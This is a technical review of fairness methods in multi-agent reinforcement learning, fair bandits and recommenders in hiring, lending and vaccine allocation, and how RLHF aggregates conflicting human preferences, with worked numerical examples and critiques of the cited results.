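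*Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), by Matthieu Zimmer and colleagues, presents a method called SOTO that gives each agent two networks. The self-oriented network learns to maximise the agent's own return and outputs a probability for each action. The team-oriented network uses these probabilities and learns to maximise a welfare function (such as the Gini function) of all the agents' returns.

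To improve welfare, an agent has to know how its actions affect the others, which would normally require a central program that sees everything. SOTO instead combines estimates that each agent makes from its own observations, ignoring the effects of other agents. The agents still have to communicate, and their policy updates go only approximately in the right direction. Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026) point out in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning* that SOTO's theoretical guarantees rely on idealised assumptions, such as a concave objective.

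### Identical agents and symmetric policies

Individual outcomes can be unfair even when every agent receives the same team reward. In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Fairness and Equivariant Policies* (2021), Niko Grupen and colleagues trained pursuers to catch an evader. When the pursuers only maximised a shared reward, their individual outcomes were unfair.

Their remedy is to make the team's joint policy equivariant, which means that if two agents exchange situations, they also exchange actions:

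π(swap(s)) = swap(π(s))

Grupen and colleagues prove that equivariant policies distribute rewards fairly if the agents are homogeneous. Suppose two identical pursuers are equally likely to start in either of two positions. For every run in which the first pursuer does better, there is an equally likely run with their roles reversed, so their expected rewards are equal. The designer doesn't need to measure rewards during use but must control every agent's policy.

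The argument fails if one pursuer is slower, because swapping the two then changes the result. It also guarantees equality only on average, so one pursuer can still get everything in a particular run because it started closer to the evader.

### Penalising gaps between groups

When agents differ, a designer can compare groups of them directly. La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, add a fairness penalty to PPO, the policy-gradient algorithm, and call the result Fair-PPO. They adapt three definitions:

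- Demographic parity requires agents with and without a sensitive attribute to have the same average expected reward.
- Counterfactual fairness requires each agent's expected reward to stay the same if the attribute is reversed for everyone.
- Conditional statistical parity requires demographic parity among agents that share a legitimate attribute, such as a preference for the same resource.

For demographic parity, the penalty is

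λ (α |G₁ − G₀| + β |V₁ − V₀|)

where G₁ and G₀ are the two groups' average total rewards in the latest run, and V₁ and V₀ are their average predicted future rewards. The numbers α and β set the weight of past and future gaps, and λ sets the strength of the whole penalty. Agents can act separately after training, but something central has to calculate the penalty during it.

One test is a game in which agents grow and eat red or blue berries, and half the agents can move only every second turn. In an earlier version of the paper, La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported that Fair-PPO reduced the gap between fast and slow agents by up to 50–60%. But with the fairest setting for demographic parity, the fast agents lost 56% of their reward and the slow ones lost 53%. For example, if they had been earning 100 and 80, they would now earn 44 and about 38. La Malfa and colleagues consider the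 similar losses an advantage, but the slow agents, whom the penalty should help, would have been much better off without it.

In the second test, three learning agents run a simulated hospital. One assigns escorts, one sends patients to wards and one moves doctors between wards. Fairness here concerns patients with and without impaired mobility, who are not learning agents.

| Program | Patients treated per day, out of 300 | Gap in patients' rewards |
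|---|---|---|
| PPO | 106 | 6.83 |
| Fair-PPO, α = 0.25, β = 0.5 | 106 | 6.62 |
| Fair-PPO, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 | 69 | 5.31 |
| SOTO | 240 | 9.10 |
| FEN | 223 | 11.76 |

The fairest version of Fair-PPO reduced the gap by 22% compared with PPO, but the hospital treated 35% fewer patients. SOTO treated 3.5 times as many patients as that version, but its gap was 1.7 times as large. An absolute gap tends to shrink when everyone gets less, so the table does not show that impaired patients were better off with Fair-PPO. A designer should report each group's result as well as the gap, or use a welfare function that includes those results.

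### Equal work and unequal skills

In a health-care team, agents may share one goal but differ in what they can do. Ekpo, Liur and colleagues (2025), in *AdaFair-MARL*, aim for an even division of completed tasks by requiring Jain's index to reach a threshold τ. During training, they subtract λ(τ − index) from the reward and keep adjusting λ:

new λ = λ + 0.01 × (average shortfall from τ)

The value of λ is kept between 0 and 20. The penalty grows while the division is too uneven and shrinks once it is even enough, so the designer chooses a level of fairness rather than the size of a penalty.

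The experiment simulates three health-care workers who must fetch equipment, perform chest compressions and give rescue breaths. It compares the method with a baseline, QMIX, which trains the agents together but lets each act on its own observations. Each figure is an average over five training runs.

| Program | Task success | Jain's index | Reported rate of meeting τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 83% | 0.33 | – |
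| QMIX, fixed λ = 10 | 87% | 0.43 | – |
| QMIX, fixed λ = 30 | 90% | 0.47 | – |
| AdaFair-MARL, τ = 0.55 | 93% | 0.60 | 100% |
| AdaFair-MARL, τ = 0.65 | 90% | 0.64 | 100% |
| AdaFair-MARL, τ = 0.75 | 90% | 0.67 | 99% |
| AdaFair-MARL, τ = 0.85 | 86% | 0.93 | 99% |

The strictest setting achieved an index almost twice that of the best fixed penalty, with slightly less success. However, some of the figures are inconsistent. If 99% of test runs had an index of at least 0.75, the average could not be below 0.74, but the reported average is 0.67. The results are good evidence that the method can balance work, but they do not show that it reliably meets the threshold a designer chooses.

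Whether balanced work is fair is a separate question. In an earlier paper that introduced the same simulator, Ekpo, La and colleagues (2025), in *Skill-Aligned Fairness in Multi-Agent Learning for Collaboration in Healthcare*, object that equal workloads can give people tasks they are not good at. They combine two measures:

α × (Gini index of the number of tasks) + (1 − α) × (mismatch between skills and tasks)

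The Gini index measures inequality and is 0 when every agent does the same number of tasks. The mismatch is the share of skill lost by not giving every task to the most skilled agent. Suppose two agents share four tasks, and one has a skill of 1 at every task while the other has a skill of 0.5. If each agent does two tasks, the Gini index is 0 and the mismatch is 0.25. If the more skilled agent does all four, the Gini index is 0.5 and the mismatch is 0. The equal split scores better if α is above one third.

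Even "equal work" is ambiguous in this example, since it could mean equal numbers of tasks or equal time. If the better worker needs 5 minutes per task and the other needs 10, giving each of them two tasks means 10 minutes of work for one and 20 for the other. Equal time would mean giving the better worker twice as many tasks. Splitting tasks equally therefore disadvantages the less skilled worker, while matching tasks to skills can exhaust the more skilled one. Patients also have an interest in being treated quickly and competently.

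The experiments do not show which balance works best. Ekpo and colleagues report that their combined measure raised the success rate from 6% to 13% compared with fairness based only on workload. But they label α = 0 as the workload-only version, while in their formula α = 0 counts only skills. In specialised teams with a strong fairness penalty, FEN, which ignores skills, succeeded 43% of the time, compared with 11% for the combined measure. Each figure is an average of only four training runs, and FEN's results varied widely between runs.

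### Unfair runs behind a fair average

Most of these studies report averages over many runs, which can hide serious unfairness in individual runs. If Jain's index is 0.98 in 95 runs and 0.40 in five, the average is 0.95. Averaging each agent's returns across runs before computing the index hides even more. In the earlier coin-toss example, where one of two departments gets everything, the index is 0.5 in every run but 1 when computed from the average returns.

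Wang and Xie's program, FairTest, searches for the unfair runs of a policy that has finished training. It works in three rounds:

1. Run the policy from random starting points to get 7,500 candidate runs.
2. Keep the 1,500 most promising candidates. The choice depends on a model that predicts unfairness and on how uncertain the agents were about their actions.
3. Make variations, for example by going back to one moment in a run, slightly changing the agents' positions and speeds, and letting the policy continue from there.
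4. Keep the best of the old and new runs, and repeat steps 3 and 4 for three generations.

A run counts as a failure if its index is at or below 0.80 for covering landmarks and for pursuit, or 0.67 for foraging. In foraging, the index is 0.67 when two agents share the food equally and the third gets none. Wang and Xie tested two policies for each task, one from training the agents separately and one from QMIX. They report giving FairTest and four other methods a budget of 18,000 runs each.

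| Task and training | Failures in random runs | Failures found by the strongest other method | Failures found by FairTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks, separate | 84 | 546 | 1,127 |
| Landmarks, QMIX | 96 | 736 | 1,055 |
| Foraging, separate | 4,702 | 6,576 | 20,592 |
| Foraging, QMIX | 4,707 | 6,369 | 19,403 |
| Pursuit, separate | 883 | 883 | 4,523 |
| Pursuit, QMIX | 433 | 433 | 1,931 |

On average, FairTest found 221% more failures than the strongest alternative, which for pursuit was running the policy at random. This figure probably overstates the search's efficiency, because FairTest appears to have used more runs than the budget allowed. In foraging, it found more failures than there were runs in the budget, and its three sets of 7,500 candidates alone require 22,500 runs.

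FairTest deliberately looks for unfairness, so its search results also do not show how often unfairness happens in normal use. Random runs are a better guide, and about 26% of them were unfair in foraging, 2–5% in pursuit and 0.5% in covering landmarks. These rates depend on the thresholds, which Wang and Xie chose so that failures would be clear but not too frequent. In foraging, one agent was more capable than the other two, so some of the inequality may reflect skill.

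A designer therefore needs both random runs to estimate how common unfairness is and a search to find the situations that cause it. Wang and Xie tested only policies trained to maximise reward, so their results don't show how many unfair runs would remain after training with FEN, SOTO or an equivariant policy, which are all designed for fairness over time or on average.

### When an agent can gain by deviating

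All the training methods above assume that agents will pursue the goal the designer gives them. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) distinguishes this cooperative setting from the one traditionally studied in game theory, where the question is whether agents will cooperate when they could do better for themselves by refusing.

The difference matters for the guarantee that Xu and colleagues give in their work on α-fairness. Their agents can have different abilities and separate policies, but all maximise the same sum of α-fair scores. They update their policies one at a time in random order, and each takes the earlier updates into account. An agent's gain or loss from an update counts for less if its expected return is already high:

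weighted advantage = Σ Aⱼ / (ν + Vⱼ)^α

Here Aⱼ is how much better an action is for agent j than its usual behaviour, Vⱼ is agent j's expected return from the start, and ν is a small positive constant.

Xu and colleagues prove that no round of updates lowers the fair objective and that the policies approach a Nash equilibrium. The proof requires positive rewards, agents that can see the full state, and exact calculations, which the practical algorithms only approximate. In a game where apples stop growing back if agents pick too many, the fair versions collected slightly more apples than their ordinary counterparts and divided them more evenly. In another game, where an agent has to clean a river before apples will grow, the fair versions gained little in efficiency, and an older fair algorithm seemed to do better. Training became unstable when α was above 1, because it depended too much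 on the agents that were learning worst.

In this proof, a Nash equilibrium means that no agent can raise the shared fair objective if only that agent changes its policy. An agent may still be able to raise its own reward. For example, if two agents each use a machine half the time and one starts using it all the time, that agent's reward doubles but the fair objective falls.

FEN has the same weakness. In the four-agent grid, a fair share of the square is at most 25% of the time, but a selfish agent held it for 88%. Two agents cannot occupy the same square, so the others could not remove an agent that refused to leave. An agent could also underreport its reward. If three agents each average 0.2 and one of them reports 0, the other two will calculate an average of 0.13, which is below their own, and hold back.

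A designer who controls the agents' rewards can make sharing worthwhile. Jiang and Lu compare FEN with agents that have a guilt penalty, which subtracts β times the amount by which an agent's reward exceeds another's. If two such agents divide one unit of reward, an agent that takes everything scores 1 − β and one that takes half scores 0.5, so sharing is better when β is above 0.5. If the agents belong to competing firms, which can remove the penalty, a third party has to enforce the division, as when a network operator allocates bandwidth. Zhang and Shah count such central control as a passive form of cooperation.

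Unfairness can also give agents a reason to leave. Nikolić, Zuziak and Pournaras (2026), in *The Optimization Trilemma*, study households that shift their electricity use to avoid blackouts and cyclists who choose less convenient stations to keep bicycles evenly spread. People who bear more than their share of the inconvenience may stop cooperating, which makes the system less efficient. The problem is similar in reinforcement learning, though the paper uses a different method.

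Equal shares do not always prevent this. Suppose two agents earn 10 together but would earn 6 and 1 alone. If they split the 10 equally, the first agent does better by leaving. If the first agent instead gets between 6 and 9, and the second gets the rest, neither is worse off than it would be alone.

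## Where fair reinforcement learning has been tried and how it can be checked

Almost every result so far comes from a simulation. Gajane and colleagues describe the methods in their review of applications as "deployed in the real-world", but the papers behind three of their main examples report only tests on past or simulated data. The hiring study reran old applications, the vaccine study simulated epidemics, and the recommendation study used recorded film ratings and loans. In a fourth example, on face recognition, reinforcement learning only chooses a setting for training the recogniser.

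| Type of evidence | What is real | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | At most the starting data | Vaccine allocation |
| Replay of records | The people and some of their outcomes | Hiring, recommendation |
| Trial with people | People's reactions, in a limited setting | The Tetris game of Claure and colleagues |
| Routine use | The decisions and their consequences | None of the above |

### A bandit that screens job applicants

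The hiring study is the most informative of the replays. Li and colleagues first released it in 2020, and the final version appeared in 2026. They obtained 88,666 applications made to a Fortune 500 company between January 2016 and April 2019 for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science. Recruiters reject about 95% of applicants after reading the résumé, and only one interview in ten leads to a hire. Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants but under 5% of hires.

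Li and colleagues trained two programs on the results of 2,617 interviews from 2016 and 2017, then had each choose among the 39,947 later applicants. Each program picked as many people as the recruiters had interviewed. The first used supervised learning, the ordinary method of prediction from past cases, and chose the applicants it thought the firm was most likely to hire. The second was a contextual bandit, which added an uncertainty bonus like the one described earlier:

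score = estimated probability of a hire + 1.96 √((x − x̄)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − x̄))

Here x is the list of an applicant's features, x̄ is the average list, and V measures how much the features vary in the training data. Suppose there is only one feature, a theatre degree, and 50 of 1,000 past interviewees had one. The bonus is then about 0.27 for theatre graduates and 0.01 for everyone else, so a theatre graduate with an estimated probability of 0.10 scores higher than an applicant without the degree whose estimated probability is 0.30.

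The features included race, ethnicity and gender, but the score contained no reward for diversity. Li and colleagues also tested supervised learning with a quota meant to match the make-up of the applicant pool.

| Who chooses | Black or Hispanic share of those chosen | Hire rate after interview |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Supervised learning | 4.2% | 32% (estimate) |
| Bandit | 24.3% | 27% (estimate) |
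| Supervised learning with a quota | 19% | about 10% (estimate) |

Both unconstrained programs were much better than the recruiters at finding people the firm would hire, but supervised learning cut the Black and Hispanic share of those picked by more than half, while the bandit more than doubled it. Li and colleagues think the quota did badly because it applied to every 100 applicants. It forced the program to pick about one Black or Hispanic applicant from each 100, however many good ones had applied.

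A more diverse selection can still fail a definition of fairness. The bandit would have interviewed about 10% of Black and Hispanic applicants and 5% of everyone else, while the recruiters interviewed 4% and 6%. The bandit is less fair than the recruiters by demographic parity, because the gap between the two groups is larger, though it runs in the opposite direction. Most of the additional interviews would have come from Asian applicants, whose share would have fallen from 57% to 43%.

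### Estimating results for people nobody interviewed

Nobody knows whether the firm would have hired an applicant whom the bandit chose but the recruiters rejected. Li and colleagues dealt with this problem in three ways.

The first check ranked only people who had been interviewed, once by the bandit's score and once by a model of the recruiters' preferences, and took the top half of each list. Among people who were in only one of the top halves, the firm had hired 17% of those picked by the bandit and 6% of those picked by the recruiter model.

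The estimates in the table come from reweighting. Suppose the bandit picks 100 applicants with similar résumés, and the recruiters interviewed ten of them and hired three. Each of the ten counts as ten people, which gives an estimate of 30 hires. This works only if the recruiters did not choose those ten for good qualities missing from the data. That is plausible here because the recruiters had not met the applicants when they chose whom to interview, and saw little that the researchers did not.

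The third method relies on the firm's random assignment of applications to screeners, some of whom were much more lenient than others. Applicants chosen by strict screeners did no better in interviews than those chosen by lenient ones, which suggests that screeners were not spotting hidden talent. Li and colleagues then estimated results for applicants who got an interview only because they were assigned a lenient screener. The hire rate was 8.5% for those with high bandit scores and 6.3% for those with low ones. The standard errors are 2.6 and 1.2 percentage points, so this difference could easily be due to chance. The evidence that the bandit has a better hire rate therefore comes mainly from the first two methods.

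### What a replay cannot show

In live use, a program learns from everyone it selects, but in the replay it could learn only from those whom the recruiters had also interviewed. Li and colleagues give the example of a bandit that selects 50 theatre graduates when the recruiters interviewed only five. Its estimate for theatre graduates stays uncertain, so their bonus stays high and it picks more of them in the next round than a live program would. Part of the 24.3% could come from this effect. If the five were also better than the other 45 in ways the data do not record, the bandit's estimate for the whole group would be too high.

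The researchers saw no sign that either program learned during the 16-month test, so they ran simulations. When they steadily raised the quality of Black applicants, the bandit detected the change sooner than supervised learning did. It also sharply reduced the number of applicants it selected from a minority group whose quality they lowered. The bandit therefore does not guarantee any group a minimum share of selections, and its effect on diversity depends on the applicant quality it finds in each group.

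The outcome is also the firm's own hiring decision, which may be biased. Performance ratings were available for only 180 of the people hired. Old records also can't show how recruiters, applicants or competing firms would react. If every firm used such a bandit, they would compete for the same overlooked candidates.

Li and colleagues say that the ideal test would assign screening methods at random. Such a test could be short at this firm, which held about 140 interviews a month, because detecting a difference between hire rates of 10% and 27% takes about 80 interviews per method (at 5% significance and 80% power). A comparison limited to Black and Hispanic interviewees would take about a year, because the recruiters choose so few of them to interview. A clinic could run the same kind of trial on a bandit that decides which patients health workers phone, if it recorded calls and health outcomes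 for each group.

### Recommending loans, films and products

FairRec is a recommender that tries to divide successful recommendations between groups of items. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Balancing Accuracy and Fairness for Interactive Recommendation with Reinforcement Learning*, give it a reward of

1 + target share − current share

when a user acts on a recommendation, and a penalty greater than 1 when the user does not. The shares are those of the recommended item's group. Suppose two regions should each receive 20% of funded loans, but one has 5% so far and the other has 50%. A newly funded loan earns 1.15 in the first region and 0.70 in the second. FairRec can therefore show each lender loans they are likely to fund and correct an imbalance later, with lenders whose interests are broader.

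On records from the lending site Kiva, 69.1% of FairRec's recommendations were successful, compared with 65.7% for the strongest existing method, and its fairness score was 0.884, compared with 0.865. On film ratings, the gain in accuracy was smaller and the gain in fairness was similar. But the film data had no protected groups, so the researchers invented ten and assigned films to them at random. The film test shows that FairRec can balance labels, but the Kiva test is closer to a real question of fairness.

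*Toward Pareto Efficient Fairness-Utility Trade-off in Recommendation through Reinforcement Learning* (Ge, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) presents MoFIR. Its single network takes the weights on clicks and fairness as an input, so a business can choose the balance between them after training. Fairness here means giving less popular items more exposure. In the table, recall is the percentage of the items a user later chose that appear in a list of 20 recommendations.

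| Weight on clicks | Recall, Etsy | Popular items' share of the list, Etsy | Recall, films | Popular items' share of the list, films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 24.7% | 82% | 22.8% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 19.4% | 64% | 19.9% | 89% |
| 0.1 | 5.9% | 23% | 1.6% | 23% |

Moderate fairness reduces recall by about a fifth on Etsy, an online marketplace, and by an eighth on films. Reducing popular items to 23% of the list lowers recall by 76% on Etsy and 93% on films. These figures may exaggerate the loss, because an obscure item the user never saw counts as a bad recommendation in the records, even if the user would have liked it. *A Survey on the Fairness of Recommender Systems* (2022) also warns that reinforcement learning is hard to evaluate with offline data.

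The timing of exposure matters too. *Revisiting Fairness-aware Interactive Recommendation* finds that short videos grow quickly, hold steady briefly and then decline sharply. Two videos with the same total exposure may therefore have had very different chances if one received its exposure after its peak.

### Vaccines, networks and smart homes

*Fair treatment allocations in social networks* (Atwood, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2019) simulates a disease that spreads between people who know each other. A healthy person with k infected contacts catches it with probability 1 − (1 − τ)ᵏ, where τ is the chance of infection from one contact. A program chooses whom to vaccinate next based on who is ill.

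Atwood and colleagues tested a learned policy for allocating vaccines in a network of 34 members of a karate club. The expected total was 58 sick days without vaccines and about 25 when the best-connected people got them first. The learned policy did not beat that simple rule, and it favoured one of the club's two communities "in an extreme way". Atwood and colleagues call their work exploratory and say that the policy's generally poor performance makes strong conclusions difficult. Gajane and colleagues report nearly the opposite, that the policy achieved fairness compared with the baselines.

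Their more useful results concern who bears the risk. Vaccinating the best-connected people first left those with a middling number of connections worst off, because they were unvaccinated and had more contacts than the least-connected people. In a chain of 11 people with one vaccine, no plan made before the outbreak could give everyone the same expected number of sick days. A plan that waited to see who fell ill first could do so, but the average number of sick days was higher than under the most efficient plan.

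Later simulations did better. In *Policy Optimization with Advantage Regularization for Long-Term Fairness in Decision Systems* (2022), policies trained with PPO beat human-designed rules on both disease control and fairness. Hu and colleagues use a similar measure of fairness, which divides each community's vaccinations by its recent infections plus one. If two communities get ten doses each and have four and nine recent infections, their ratios are 2 and 1, so by this measure the equal split is unfair to the second.

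The applications to networks and smart homes concern sharing resources. Gajane and colleagues describe Arianpoo and Leung's system for wireless networks in which data hops between several devices. Connections that need many hops usually get less than their share. Each sender learns from local measures of fairness and adjusts its transmission settings. The system helped the longer connections with little effect on the shorter ones, and improved overall performance by 10–20%.

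FaiR-IoT, by Salma Elmalaki, adapts driver-assistance systems and smart homes to their users. Gajane and colleagues report that it made the systems 1.5 times fairer and improved users' experience by 40–60% compared with non-personalised systems. Reuel and Ma note that it measures fairness by the coefficient of variation, which ignores the size of the benefits, so a buyer would also need to see each resident's result.

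### Can anyone see why a policy treats them worse?

Gajane and colleagues point out that it is difficult to diagnose which parts of the input affect a decision in deep reinforcement learning. The hiring bandit is easier to inspect because its score is the sum of an estimated probability and a bonus, which an auditor can examine separately. Li and colleagues found that Black and Hispanic applicants received slightly larger bonuses on average.

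The researchers also removed race, ethnicity and gender from the data and ran the bandit again. The Black and Hispanic share fell from 24% to 14%, and the Asian share rose from 43% to 63%. One reason is that the original bandit had given Asian applicants low bonuses because they were common in the data. Another is that it had given them less credit than other applicants for attending a top-ranked university. No rejected applicant could have discovered this alone. An auditor would need the program, the data and permission to rerun the program.

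The score is less helpful to rejected applicants. "Your background is too common" may be accurate, but nobody can act on it, and the program updates after every 100 applicants.

FairRec is harder to interpret because neural networks turn a user's history and the groups' current shares into a ranking of items. An auditor could still keep the history fixed, change the recorded shares and see which recommendations change. With MoFIR, the auditor could vary the weight on fairness in the same way. Run-time monitors and FairTest can find unfair results but do not explain them. The causal method of Deng and colleagues can show how much of a gap between groups comes from the policy and how much from the environment, but it does not explain an individual decision.

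### Attacks on fairness

Zhang and Wang's 2026 algorithms, described earlier, can withstand a limited amount of falsified reward in some contextual bandits. The hiring bandit and FairRec have other weaknesses, which come from their definitions of success.

The hiring study counts a declined offer as a failure. A competitor could exploit this by sending people who do well in interviews and then turn the job down. Suppose the firm has hired 6 of 20 interviewees from a small group and 300 of 1,000 from a large one. Adding ten such applicants to each group would cut the small group's hire rate from 30% to 20%, but the large group's only to 29.7%. A bandit algorithm would probably keep interviewing people from the small group, and its estimate could recover, while a program without exploration might stop interviewing them.

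An attacker can exploit FairRec's fairness term. Suppose a group has reached its target share of 10%. If fake purchases raise its recorded share to 30%, the reward for a genuine purchase falls from 1 to 0.8, and the reward then favors recommending the group less. A recommender without a fairness term would not have this weakness. The designer could reduce the risk by counting only verified purchases towards the shares.

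### Legal duties

Liu, Liu and colleagues note that American discrimination law requires fair treatment in areas such as employment, education and housing, so a job recommender is subject to legal requirements that a film recommender is not.

According to a 2025 summary of the law by Li and colleagues, the US agency that enforces equal employment looks for disparate treatment, which means treating applicants differently because of their demographic group, and for substantial differences in success rates between groups. The European Union's Equal Treatment Directive similarly distinguishes between direct and indirect discrimination.

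A firm can risk breaking the first rule while trying to comply with the second. The original hiring bandit used race in its scores, so two people with otherwise identical résumés could get different results. Quotas often face legal challenges for a similar reason. The version without demographic data avoids this direct use of race. Black and Hispanic applicants made up 14% of its selections and 13% of the pool, and the estimated hire rate fell only slightly. But White applicants made up 23% of its selections and 29% of the pool, so the firm would still have to record demographic data and compare success rates between groups.

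## How learning from human feedback combines differing preferences

A chatbot trained with RLHF learns from many people who compare its answers and often disagree. Reuel and Ma say that how developers combine these preferences is understudied. The choice of method matters even if the raters represent the public perfectly, because the trained model can still fail to reflect the preferences of 40% of them.

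### How a 60/40 split becomes 98/2

Developers usually turn comparisons into rewards with the Bradley-Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, the model assumes that

Pr(a person prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training the reward model finds the rewards that make the recorded choices most likely. Suppose 60% of people always prefer A and 40% always prefer B. The best fit has σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 0.6, so the gap in reward is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405.

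The developer then trains the language model, π, to maximise

E[r(y)] − τ Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

where y is an answer, π₀ is the model before this stage and the sum runs over all possible answers. The sum, known as the KL divergence, measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, and τ sets the penalty for moving. The best policy gives each answer with a probability proportional to π₀(y) e^(r(y)/τ). If the starting model gives A and B equally often and τ is 0.1, the odds in favour of A are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. The trained model therefore gives A about 98% of the time.

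| People who prefer A | Model gives A, τ = 1 | Model gives A, τ = 0.5 | Model gives A, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 75% | 75% | 90% | Over 99.9% |

The reward model captures the split accurately, and the next stage of training exaggerates it.

Other rules give different results. Suppose each person gets 1 from their preferred answer and 0 from the other. If the model gives A with probability p, the two groups get p and 1 − p. A max-min rule makes the smaller of these as large as possible, so it gives A 50% of the time. Proportional representation gives A 60% of the time, as does maximising a welfare function that weights each group by its size, 0.6 ln p + 0.4 ln(1 − p).

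The right rule for combining preferences depends on why people disagree. In an example from the statistical survey by Liu and colleagues, a user asks who the president of South Africa is, and one of the two answers names a former president. If 40% of raters chose that answer, proportional representation would make the model repeat the mistake 40% of the time. On a question of taste or values, the 40% would not be mistaken. Pooled comparisons look the same in both cases, and would also look the same if every rater were undecided and chose the minority answer 40% of the time.

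### Averaging as a Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a standard reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons an answer wins against the others. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs chosen uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

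Suppose there are three answers. 60% of people rank them A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Wins against the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% |

B has the highest reward, although 60% of people prefer A to B. With τ = 0.1 and an even starting point, the trained model gives B about 95% of the time. If the comparisons had not included C, it would have given A 98% of the time. Adding C reverses the result even though nobody prefers C to B. B may be a good compromise, since nobody ranks it last, but the developer did not choose it for that reason.

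Raters can also gain by lying. If the 60% claim to prefer C to B, the averages become 60% for A, 40% for B and 50% for C, so their first choice, A, wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn of this incentive, which voting theorists have long known about. Learning a separate reward for each group does not necessarily remove this incentive. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* later research showing that such methods, including their own, are open to strategic misreporting. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) examines the problem.

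A Borda count also ignores how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot that could mention Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Suppose 80% of its users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of utility by reading about the grants, while each of the others gains 50. Mentioning the grants gives an average gain of 9.2, but 80% of comparisons go against it, so the chatbot learns to leave them out. The paper proves that no method can always rank answers by average utility from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. A standard reward model does get the ranking right if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every answer. That condition suits random noise much better than it suits a subject that matters far more to one group.

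Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores instead of a single one. They tested it on comparisons in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, with no labels showing which was which. In one version, differences between answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness alone, but only 53% for the two combined. A developer could use such a drop to detect disagreement without knowing which raters disagree.

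A developer can also rank answers by the low end of their range of scores, which penalises controversial answers. When the researchers did this with another version of the model, it preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on 13% of prompts designed to defeat safety training, compared with 25% for a standard reward model. This method would not help the low-income students, because most users give information about grants a low score.

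### When the fitted reward breaks voting axioms

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) tests reward models against two conditions from voting theory. Pareto optimality requires the reward model to rank one answer above another if everyone prefers the first. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if a single ranking agrees with the majority on every pair of answers, and the reward model can express that ranking, the model produces it.

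They study linear reward models, which score each answer by a weighted sum of a fixed list of features. They prove that fitting the weights with the Bradley-Terry model, or with a broad class of similar methods, can violate both conditions. A simplified version of their construction has four answers with two features each.

| Answer | Features | Rank for 60% of people | Rank for 40% of people | Fitted score |
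|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.51 |
| B | 1, 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.30 |
| C | −0.01, 0.005 | 3 | 1 | −0.002 |
| D | 0, 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Everyone prefers C to D, but the reward model scores D higher. The fitted weights are about 0.2 and 0.1, and they depend almost entirely on the large differences between A, B and the other two answers. The comparison between C and D has little influence because their features are nearly the same. A linear model with weights of 1 and 3 would have produced the majority's ranking.

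The scores of C and D differ so little that the trained model would treat them almost identically. Ge and colleagues describe their results as theoretical and note that the Bradley-Terry model satisfies Pareto optimality when it can give any answer any score. Developers usually train the features along with the weights, as Liu and colleagues explain, so real reward models are less restricted than the ones in the proof. The theorem does not show how often real reward models break the conditions.

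Ge and colleagues also present a rule that satisfies both axioms. It scores each answer by how many others it beats by majority vote, then fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it chooses the highest-scoring answer that a linear model could put there without contradicting a unanimous preference. However, the rule always puts an answer first if a majority ranks it first, so it favours A in the 60/40 example. Satisfying these axioms therefore does not protect a minority. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) and *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) continue this line of research.

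### How far below the best average a model can fall

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask whether RLHF at least serves people well on average. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. In their model, each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer and chooses x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). The higher β is, the more reliably people choose the answer with the higher utility.

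Some distortion is unavoidable. Suppose that β = 5 and that a fifth of people get a utility of 1 from answer A and 0 from every other answer, while everyone else gets 0 from A and 0.1 from each of the others. Every answer, including A, then wins about half of its comparisons, so the data don't show that A is better. But A has an average utility of 0.20 and the others have only 0.08, so a method that has to guess among many answers will probably choose one whose average utility is 2.5 times lower than A's.

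If each person makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many answers. For large β this is about β/2. With more comparisons per person, the bound still holds for methods that do not favour an answer that loses to every other one.

Nash learning from human feedback reaches this bound. It searches for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against every other policy the developer allows. The table gives the approximate distortion for large β.

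| Method | Model free to move from its starting point | Model must stay near its starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | β/2 | β/2 |
| RLHF | Between β and β²/4 | Can grow exponentially with β |

The results for RLHF also apply to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

The exponential case needs unusual data. Suppose β = 10 and nearly everyone gets a utility of 0.1 from A, 0 from B and 1 from C, while one person in 5,500 gets 1 from B and 0 from the others. Suppose also that nearly all the comparisons involve C. B beats C slightly more often than A does, because the few people who like B almost always choose it over C, so B gets a higher reward than A. If the starting model almost never gives C and training has to keep the model close to its old behaviour, RLHF favours B over A, even though B's average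 utility is about 550 times lower.

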